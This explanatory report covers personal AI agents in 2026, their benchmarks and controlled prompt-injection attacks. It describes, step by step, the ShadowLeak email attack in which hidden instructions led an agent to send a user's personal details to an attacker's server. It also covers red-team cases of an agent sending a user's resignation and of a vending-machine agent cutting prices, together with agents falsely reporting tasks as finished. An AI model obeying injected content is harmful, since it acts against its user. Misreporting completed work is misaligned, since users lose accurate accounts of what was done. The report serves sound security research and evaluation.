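# Security, transparency and trust in AI agents that act across a person's applications and accounts

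## What personal agents are and how web content can mislead them

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person in their own applications and accounts. It can read their email, browse the web while signed in as them, fill in forms, book travel and buy things. Agents grew out of chatbots, which answer questions and draft text but leave the user to act on the results. In ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press reporter explained that a chatbot can help to word an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply.

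Companies began releasing personal agents to the public in 2025, and in autumn 2026 Meta and OpenAI launched always-on versions for consumers. By then, models could operate everyday software well enough to make these products worth having. Progress was slower on protecting agents from hostile content, keeping usable records of what they do, giving users good reasons to trust them, and agreeing on common standards for their actions. All four problems come up in a 2025 attack in which one incoming email could make ChatGPT send personal details out of a user's mailbox.

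### The agent loop

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own, so the agent's maker surrounds it with software that offers a fixed set of actions, such as searching mail, opening a web page, clicking a button or sending a message. The model receives the maker's instructions, the user's request and the list of available actions, then produces a description of one action. The software carries out that action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses the longer input to produce its next output. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, hits a limit or has to wait for the user.

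OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This probably takes several turns of the loop, in which the agent finds the receipt in the mailbox, opens the product page and the policy page, fills in a form and waits for the user's answer. By the time the form is ready, the model has read a receipt and two web pages that the user didn't write.

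Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the user or the agent's maker could have written. The term covers nearly everything useful that an agent reads, so it does not imply that the content is suspicious. The agent often has to act on this content. If a competent agent reads on a shop's policy page that the shop takes refund claims through a form and ignores emails, it uses the form. Text from strangers is therefore supposed to influence what the agent does next, but it is difficult to let it influence some things and not others.

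A chatbot starts working when the user types something. An always-on agent can also start without a new message from the user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT has been able since 29 September 2026 to start a task by itself when something changes in a connected application, such as when new information arrives in a channel the user asked it to monitor. Google's agent accepts recurring triggers. When an agent monitors a channel, an outsider's message can start a task while the user may be asleep.

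### Three routes into an account

An agent needs a way into the user's accounts, and current products use three.

A connector is a software link that lets an agent read or act in an application without using its screen. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), the company's agent has built-in connectors for Gmail, Docs and Sheets that need no setup. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI added a connector for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar that lets ChatGPT search a user's inbox and change calendar entries. Connectors are well suited to granting partial access. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that users can choose whether its agent may only read their mail or also send it.

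Most websites have no connector, and for those the agent can use a browser that is signed in as the user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both launched in 2025, are browsers with an agent inside. Other products give the agent its own browser on the maker's computers. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier agent that prompted the user to log in when a site required it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI's newer agents could sign in with passwords the user had stored in a password manager. This saves the user a chore, but it also removes a prompt that would have shown the user which site the agent was about to enter.

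The broadest route is control of the screen or the operating system. The agent looks at the display and uses the pointer and keyboard, or handles files directly, so it can use programs that have neither a connector nor a web page. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 allows ChatGPT to operate a Mac or another desktop computer in the background while its owner works on something else. According to Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026), Google planned a similar agent for the summer of 2026 that would manage local files from within its Mac application.

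### What the service at the other end receives

All three routes depend on delegated authority, meaning that the user lends the agent their access rights, so services treat the agent's actions as the user's. A shop or mail provider generally decides whether to allow a request by checking the rights of the account it comes from, without checking who or what decided to make it. If the account may send mail, the provider sends the message, and the recipient sees the user's name on it.

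How much authority an agent has over a user's account depends a good deal on how it connects. With a connector, the service usually issues a separate key after the user consents, and it can restrict that key to reading or cancel it without changing the user's password. A browser session tends to carry every right the account has, so someone who wants an agent to check a delivery date on a shopping site will typically also have given it the power to place orders there. This conflicts with least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should get only the access its present task needs. Some payment systems grant narrower access. For example, when Meta's agent pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, Link generates a single-use card number and keeps the real card details hidden.

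### The products as of December 2026

OpenClaw is an agent that users install themselves. By May 2026, it was familiar enough for Tom's Guide to use it as a point of comparison in *Google unveils Gemini Spark*.

Google announced the rival agent, Gemini Spark, on 19 May 2026, according to an executive's post cited in TestingCatalog's *Google unveils 24/7 Gemini Spark AI agent for advanced tasks*. Spark runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user's device is locked or off. Google first offered it as a beta to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States, and on 29 July announced it for AI Pro subscribers in Australia.

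Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, for adults in the United States only. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it does its work on a virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud. Most of what it does is free, and Meta sells subscriptions for heavier use.

OpenAI unveiled its agents, called dots, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing code among their uses. Each dot has its own cloud computer. At first, a personal account needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI opened dots to all subscribers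 to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, after a trial with selected Plus subscribers in November. In September, dots were a beta that ChatGPT Enterprise customers had to switch on, but by December OpenAI had them on by default.

Some newer features also affect how much of other people's writing reaches an agent. In October, OpenAI began letting Pro users in the US text their dots, but each dot can exchange texts only with its owner. Keverenge reported that dots are also due to get email addresses so that people can copy them into a conversation. Anyone who knows an email address can ordinarily write to it, so much of the dots' exposure to other people's writing will depend on whose messages OpenAI lets through.

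### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content so that an agent does something its user did not ask for. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry the user's authority. The term dates from 2022. In 2023, security researchers led by Kai Greshake demonstrated attacks through content that a model retrieves while working for a user, which is the form of prompt injection that matters for personal agents.

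People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its maker's rules, perhaps to obtain instructions for something dangerous. In prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is usually the one harmed. The attacker may never have used the product and doesn't need the victim's password. The agent already has the victim's access, so the attacker only has to get it to read a piece of text.

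An early attack on AI agents could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any agent that visited. Models often obeyed, according to Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Models have since become harder to fool that way, and the most effective attacks OpenAI now sees look more like social engineering, in which an attacker gives a false but plausible reason for a request. These attacks are hard to recognise by their wording because they can read like genuine requests.

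### One email from start to finish

OpenAI illustrated this with an attack on ChatGPT that researchers at the security company Radware had reported to it in 2025. The researchers named the flaw ShadowLeak. It affected Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that searches many sources and writes a report from them. Deep Research was an early and limited kind of agent, but it already combined the two abilities that mattered here, since it could browse the web while connected to a user's Gmail.

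The attacker in this scenario controls only an email to the victim. Radware's researchers wrote the email themselves, and it looked like ordinary office correspondence. The victim does not have to open it or click on anything.

Later, the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source that could supply information about a new employee process. The request is harmless but broad. To fulfil it, the agent can use the user's mailbox and the open web, and the user has knowingly granted access to both.

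The agent then runs its loop as designed. It reads the day's messages, including the attacker's, and treats the instructions in that message as part of its task. It searches the mailbox for the user's full name and address and finds them in another email. It then opens a web address on the attacker's server, sending the personal details with the request. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*, all of this happened without the user's confirmation, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

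A name and an address would have leaked in this demonstration. In *ShadowLeak* (2025), Radware argued that much more was at risk, including health information, deal data, legal strategy and login credentials. That list is a security vendor's view of what a business mailbox might contain, and the demonstration did not extract such material. Still, the mechanism is not limited to names and addresses, since the agent could read the rest of the mailbox just as easily.

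In OpenAI's testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with that particular request. An attack success rate like this is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. OpenAI counted attempts with one email and one request, but did not publish how many it made. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Radware's own figure was 100%. Both figures could be accurate, since the rate can change with the exact email, the request and the version of the product. They measure how often a finished attack worked under favourable conditions, not the chance that an ordinary user would have lost data. The request in OpenAI's test directed the agent to the subject of the malicious email and told it to consult every source. A user who wanted only a list of the day's meetings might have been safer. OpenAI also wrote that most attacks of this type known to it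 fail because its training makes the model refuse.

Radware's researchers reached their result after a long period of trial and error, trying many versions of the email before the agent complied. This was an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker revises it in response to the defence. Someone who had tried only an early version would have seen it fail and might have concluded that the product was secure.

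OpenAI's engineers analyse attacks like this one by looking for a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the mailbox was the source and the browser was the sink. Removing either would have stopped the leak, but the user would not have got the report they had asked for. A sandbox is an isolated computer, browser or process that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. It would not have been enough by itself, because the agent needed both the mailbox and the web for its task. The sandbox would have had to restrict which web addresses the agent could contact, or what it could send to them. An approval request, in which the agent shows an intended action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it, might also have worked. ChatGPT now has a similar check, which looks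 for information from the conversation being sent to a third party and then either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

Radware reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in August. The public learned of it on 18 September.

### Four questions for the evidence

Fixing one flaw does not solve the general security problem. An agent's security depends on how often someone who controls only a piece of untrusted content can make it act against its user, and on how much damage can follow. Controlled attacks can measure how often this happens, provided the attackers are allowed to adapt. The potential damage depends more on the product's design and on what the user has connected to it. Reports of flaws in released products add some evidence about both frequency and damage.

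The user in the ShadowLeak scenario would have had no sign that anything had gone wrong. An employer's security staff might also have missed it, because the data left from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the company's own network. Transparency therefore depends on whether people can find out afterwards what an agent did. Activity logs and audit trails are easy to confuse. An activity log is the list of an agent's past and present actions that the product shows its user. An audit trail is a record complete and tamper-resistant enough for someone else to establish what the agent did, on whose authority and why. Meta promises Muse's users "a complete audit trail". One can check whether that record, or any other maker's, meets this definition by examining the makers' documents and the logs themselves.

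Research on trust can test whether people's confidence in an agent matches its actual reliability. There is some reason to doubt that it does. The Tom's Guide writer guessed that a typical web user would not install OpenClaw and hand over their calendar, but would be happy for Spark to contact their friends, agree on a date, find a venue and put it in the diary. If this one journalist's guess is right, people will give one agent much the same authority they refuse another, largely because they already use the first company's products. How users supervise a running agent also matters. They can require it to request approval for every sensitive step, or they can give it standing permission, which is advance consent to a class of actions. User studies can measure whether people notice a harmful action when an agent presents it for approval, and how much they approve without scrutiny.

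Standardisation concerns everyone else who deals with the agent. When an agent signs in to a shop with its user's stored password, can the shop tell that it is dealing with a program, who made it, and what the user allowed it to do? Could a bank let an agent read a balance but not make transfers? The evidence consists of published technical specifications, how widely agent makers and websites have adopted them, and the laws that assign responsibility when an agent does something its user never wanted.

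## Tests of what agents can do across everyday applications

Researchers measure agents' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that different agents attempt under the same conditions. On short tasks in ordinary software, the best agents now outscore the people researchers tested for comparison. They do worse on long tasks and on requests worded as real users might write them. An agent with a high average score can still be too unreliable to work unsupervised.

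### From WebArena to OSWorld 2.0

WebArena, released in 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. A program checks the agent's answer or the state of the site afterward. Shuyan Zhou and colleagues, who built the benchmark, reported that people completed about 78% of the tasks, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, completed about 14%.

In 2024, OSWorld extended this kind of test from the browser to a whole Linux desktop. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a prepared state, and a script checks the files and settings afterwards. People completed 72.36% of the tasks. Greverse, a technology site, lists scores for Anthropic's Claude models of 14.9% in October 2024, 28.0% in February 2025 and 72.5% in February 2026. OSWorld's maintainers have since released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*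 (2026), which reproduces the official results as of 7 August, the top agent scores 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% without writing code or receiving a hidden description of the screen's layout.

Agents have done just as well with office software in a browser. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost points mostly by misreading the page, and they usually reported the work as done anyway, so a user who relied on those reports would have missed most of these errors.

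An OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests longer work, with 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read the policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and respond to a new email that arrives while it is working. The researchers score each task against an average of 27 checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit.

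In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Two of the strongest models completed 20–24% of tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes, but no model completed any that would take more than 163 minutes. The agents could generally operate the software, but they failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks.

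Scores have risen since then. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run, so these figures are not directly comparable with June's. On either version, the best agent fully completed fewer than half of these long tasks.

### Tasks built on one person's records

Most of OSWorld 2.0 is professional work, but a personal agent also has to navigate years of one person's messages, orders and payments. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated Linux computer filled with the records of one fictional user, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. The records include 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders across 17 web applications that are already signed in. They are consistent across applications, so a trip appears in his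 calendar, his bank account and his messages.

The researchers adapted the 184 tasks from requests that OpenClaw users shared in an online community. About a third are single actions, such as sending a colleague $100 after checking that she is in Michael's contacts. Others require the agent to combine records, for instance to decide whether Michael can afford two trips, or to infer a habit not stated in any record, such as how much he usually tips. A second AI model examines the agent's actions and screenshots and judges whether the run met each of the task's criteria. Tasks have 6.5 criteria on average.

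Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting every criterion on 55.4% of tasks and earning 81.8% partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed 39.1% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 29.3%. Opus fully completed 66% of tasks in one application and 36% of tasks that spanned seven or more. Agents most often failed a criterion because they declared the task finished too early or never opened an application it required. Inventing facts about the user accounted for 31 failed criteria, compared with 354 for stopping too early.

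Newer models do better. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (2026), Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 38 of these tasks, chosen to represent the whole set. It earned between 88% and 94% partial credit, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. The comparable score for Opus 4.6 is 81.8%, rather than 55.4%.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for phones. Its simulated iPhone has 26 apps holding the records of an invented user. Of the 133 tasks, 27 use a single app and 60 require the agent to carry information between apps. The other 46 require it to work out something from the user's history, such as their most common journey, and often to act on it. An AI judge passed or failed each run, and its verdicts matched human judgments in 89% of the 128 runs the researchers checked.

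With screenshots alone, the best model passed 29% of the phone tasks. The researchers also tried giving agents a structured list of the buttons and labels on the screen, along with commands such as one that opens an app directly. With these additions, Opus 4.6 passed 52% of tasks overall. It passed 82% of single-app tasks but only 37% of those that spanned several apps. The list comes from an Apple developer tool that a consumer agent can't use, so 29% is the better guide to what a phone agent could have done with those models. About half of the leading models' failures with this extra access came from reaching the 50-step limit. In the rest, the agent gave up or stopped just short of finishing.

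### The same tasks in a user's own words

Benchmark instructions are usually more complete and precise than real requests. To measure how much this matters, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, used 74 existing tasks and had an AI model play 44 different users, including older adults, students and domain experts. The simulated user put the task into their own words and answered the agent's questions, and the agent never saw the original instruction. Thirty-eight tasks involved finding information on live websites, and an AI judge scored these against a list of requirements. The other 36 involved taking actions on copies of real sites, and a program checked the state of those copies.

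Average task completion across nine models fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the users' own requests, on a scale where 1 means the agent met every requirement. Every model lost at least 28% of its score. Kimi K3 scored highest on the original instructions, at 0.768. GPT-6 Astra fell from 0.675 to 0.434. Completion was lowest for requests from simulated older adults, at 0.402.

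In 59.9% of the cases in which a score fell, the agent acted on the user's request but got at least one requirement wrong. Users leaving things out explained only 17.1%. Another 11.2% were not really failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop for a review or leave the last step to them, while the checker expected a finished action. In one such case, an agent failed the task because it stopped before sending a job offer, although its cautious user wanted it to stop and gave it their highest rating.

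The simulated users were also poor at telling whether the work was complete. They initially believed that 56% of 800 failed action tasks were done, and this fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. Misleading reports from the agents contributed to these mistakes, so an agent's closing message is weak evidence that it did the job. Real people might react differently, because simulated users tend to be more polite and give more complete information.

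### Speed and cost

An accurate agent can still be too slow or expensive to use. Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents under standard conditions, from receiving an instruction to stopping. On 50 representative OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting scored 90.8% and took 90 seconds on average. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% in 127 seconds, at about 11 cents per task. A published human reference time for the original benchmark is 112 seconds. That figure covers a different set of tasks, but agents are no longer much slower than people at this kind of work.

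More reasoning sometimes saved time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium, because at low it kept repeating actions that had already failed.

Personal tasks and long workflows take more time. Astra needed 8 to 10 minutes and $4 to $5 for each MyPCBench task. On a representative set of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, it earned 75% partial credit in about 15 minutes for $7.39. In June, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, but it ran on the full set and with different surrounding software. A wait of several minutes matters less when an always-on agent works in the cloud while its user does something else, but it also makes the user less likely to be watching.

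### Why agents improved

These benchmarks provide evidence about several changes that probably helped agents improve. They don't isolate the effect of each change, because newer agents usually differ from older ones in their model, training and surrounding software all at once.

Agents have become better at reading and operating screens. In the iOSWorld experiments, much of the benefit of extra screen data came from avoiding routine interface problems. Of the 26 tasks that Opus 4.6 failed using screenshots but passed with the extra data, about 70% involved problems with the home screen or switching apps. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis found that several leading models lost no points to browser actions and that misread values were the main remaining problem. Office software in a browser may be easier to control than a phone, so progress may explain only part of the difference.

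Reinforcement learning has probably helped too. A model attempts tasks many times, and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Computer tasks suit this method well because a program can often check the result, for example by looking for the right event in a calendar. Aggarwal and colleagues point to a series of models that developers trained specifically for computer use, often on large numbers of automatically generated tasks with checkable results. These models are evidence that the method is widely used, but they don't show how much it contributed to any particular product.

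Agents can also keep making progress for longer. On MyPCBench, Opus 4.6's results were still improving at the 100-step limit, while OpenAI's models levelled off at about 60 steps and the open-weight Qwen models at about 25. Newer agents also get more done between looks at the screen. Astra typically completed an OSWorld task in about six batches of actions, each of which could contain several clicks and keystrokes.

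Connectors and code let an agent avoid the screen. iOSWorld gave a small Qwen model structured tools for each app in place of taps and swipes, and the model's pass rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8%. In the office tests, replacing the browser with code tools raised the top models' scores by only about two points, but cut the cost to between a third and a half of what it had been. The gain in accuracy may therefore be largest for models that struggle with screens.

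### Why average scores overstate readiness

A small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of failure over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would complete it about 95% of the time. For a 300-step task, roughly the length Claude Opus 4.7 needed on OSWorld 2.0, the success rates would be about 5% and 74%.

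The calculation is too pessimistic when an agent notices and corrects its mistakes, though on OSWorld 2.0 agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair. The calculation also assumes that steps are independent, which is doubtful. Aggarwal and colleagues provide some evidence against this assumption. They ran Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never, for an average success rate of 87.2%. If each attempt at each task had an independent 87.2% chance of success, Astra would have completed only about 25 tasks in all five runs, and there would almost certainly have been no task that it failed every time.

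Astra's failures in this test came mostly from particular tasks it could not do, and random slips played a small part. A task that worked once will therefore probably work again, which helps someone who wants the same report every week. This helps less with a new request, because the user can't know in advance whether the agent will always fail at it. The tasks also started from the same state every time, whereas a real mailbox changes daily. They were short, at about 19 actions each, so the test provides no evidence about consistency over hundreds of steps.

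Some repeated failures may come from errors in the benchmark. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, had recorded as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval about 10% to 22%). In most of the wrong verdicts, the checker had rejected a valid result. In the others, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task required the agent to find the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

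These errors make agents look worse than they are. If the same share applied to an agent that scored 80%, its corrected score would be about 83%. However, the researchers examined only recorded failures, and a benchmark can also pass work it should fail. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the stops along the way, a driving route can pass.

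Checking intermediate steps can also lower a score. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and graded agents on those. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

Among the genuine failures in the audit of 150 runs, planning errors and failures to check results were each more than twice as common as errors in carrying out actions, such as clicking the wrong control. In one run, the agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

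Averages also give the same weight to failures with very different consequences. An agent that can't work out its user's usual tip wastes a few minutes, while one that sends $100 to the wrong contact loses money. A user deciding what to delegate needs to know how often the second kind of failure happens, which an overall success rate doesn't show.

### What the tests leave out

None of the three benchmarks built around individual users includes an attacker. The researchers generated Michael Scott's mailbox themselves, so an agent is not penalized for trusting every message in it. OSWorld 2.0 rewards agents for changing their plans when a new email arrives. The same behavior is dangerous when the sender is dishonest, so capability scores can't replace attack success rates.

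Benchmarks rarely check for unintended damage. Yuan and colleagues added checks for harmful side effects to some of their tasks and found that capable agents could make good progress while causing harm. One agent published a software project that contained a secret access key. Another found that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. A benchmark that inspects only the requested result would miss both accidents, and similar ones can happen in real use.

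The money and the other people in these tests are simulated. MyPCBench restores the computer to a saved state before each task, which undoes any mistaken transfer, whereas a real bank customer may be unable to reverse one. The friends and colleagues who receive an agent's messages are database entries, so nobody is hurt or misled if the agent sends them something private. The services are also unusually easy for an agent to access. MyPCBench signs the agent in beforehand, and Li and colleagues dropped websites that block automated access. A personal agent has to deal with such sites, and with people who never agreed to receive messages from a program.

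## Controlled attacks on agents

Researchers test how often hostile content can turn an agent against its user by giving the agent an ordinary task and planting an attack in something it will read. In 2025, attacks on the models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser agents succeeded more than 20% of the time on some of the companies' own tests. By late 2026, both companies were reporting success rates below 10%, and sometimes zero. A persistent attacker can succeed more often than those averages suggest, and even a small chance per attack adds up for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day.

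### How an attack experiment works

Many later tests follow the pattern of AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. In one of its tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The attacker controls text in that file and succeeds if the agent sends money to the attacker's account. A program then checks the simulated bank's records to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it paid the attacker.

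The benchmark has 97 user tasks in a simulated office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security test cases. Each agent gets three scores: the share of tasks it completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

The attack success rate means little without the other two scores. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. A weak agent can also look secure, because it may try to follow the attacker's instructions and fail.

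The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding an attack detector cut the success rate to 8%.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Those first attacks were fixed in advance, which can make an agent look much safer than it is. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) then wrote new attacks for the test, and the strongest of these worked in 81% of cases against the same agent.

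In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used methods that could adjust to each defence, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest for human attackers, and success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. The more than 500 people who entered the contest collectively beat every defence they faced.

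These attackers had many attempts and plenty of computing power, and many of the defences were research prototypes, so 90% is not an estimate for any consumer product. But the study is a strong reason to discount any near-zero success rate measured only with attacks written before the defence existed.

Public competitions test agents against many adaptive attackers at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large one in which contestants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios, either directly in the chat or through outside content. More than 60,000 attacks, about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing data or making an improper payment. But nearly all the agents the researchers evaluated failed on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

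The Indirect Prompt Injection Challenge, held in late 2025, tested only attacks placed in outside content. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

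The average attack success rate in a contest depends partly on how contestants spend their time. Someone who finds a working attack may send variants of it to every model, which raises the rate, while beginners lower it. The number of attempts needed to break each agent is probably more informative.

### Browser agents in 2025

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its safety tests before release, covers 31 attack scenarios. With no defences, 62% of the attacks succeeded. Adding instructions to the model's prompt cut this to 47%, and the rate for the final model was 23%. OpenAI had picked scenarios that worked on earlier versions, so these figures do not estimate how often a typical attack would succeed. After reviewing the remaining failures by hand, OpenAI judged only one to be truly concerning.

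Operator also had a separate monitor that checked the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts (99%) from red-teaming sessions and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. It had caught only 79% before an update. Testers had discovered new attacks in one session, and OpenAI took only a day to update the monitor. The 99% rate therefore applies to attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

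OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) separates attacks by the attacker's goal. The agent resisted 99.5% of artificially generated attacks in a text-only browser and ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions from red-teaming in a visual browser. It did worse against data theft, resisting 78% of attempts to steal information already in its conversation and 67% of attempts in which it first had to fetch the information, as Deep Research did in the ShadowLeak attack.

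On both theft tests, the newest version of Operator had scored slightly higher, at 80% and 75%, so a newer and more capable agent is not necessarily safer. All these scores are for the model without the monitors, approval requests and network restrictions that OpenAI added. The card does not give the number of attacks in each test.

Anthropic began previewing its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. It tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without safeguards and 11.2% with them.

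Later that year Anthropic switched to an adaptive attacker that got 100 attempts in each test environment. It reported that 8.0% of these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Safeguards had halved the success rate in August's fixed test, but the older ones reduced it much less against an attacker that could keep trying.

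The 1.4% is the share of attacks that worked. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked is probably higher, and that number matters more to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### Automated red-teaming and adversarial training

Human red-teaming is slow, so OpenAI has automated it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an attack and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it. The attacker then receives a record of the agent's actions and reasoning, revises the attack and tries again. OpenAI trains the attacker on the results with reinforcement learning. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's private reasoning.

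In one attack it found, the attacker controlled an email in the user's inbox. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive.

OpenAI then trained the browser agent to resist such attacks (adversarial training) and had rolled out the new version to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025. It did not publish the attacks' success rates before or after this training. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

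OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, trains together with the models it attacks (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The training software picks a task and one place that the attacker may alter, such as a single search result or a downloaded report. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defending model, submits its best one, and earns a reward if that attack succeeds within the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting and for completing the user's task, which discourages it from refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which become harder training material for the defenders.

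OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company tested its finished attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Challenge, with its older model GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

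If GPT-Red is that much better than people at finding weaknesses, resisting its attacks is stronger evidence of security than resisting a fixed list. But it is a single attacker with one training history, and OpenAI uses it both to train and to test its models. A model could learn to resist the attacks GPT-Red uses most while remaining vulnerable to others.

### Direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6

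In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the first model it trained on attacks from the finished version of GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct attack, a user types something to override the rules set by OpenAI or the product's developer. In an indirect attack, the kind that matters for personal agents, the instructions arrive through a tool or outside content.

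TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol, the flagship version. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against the cheaper versions, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

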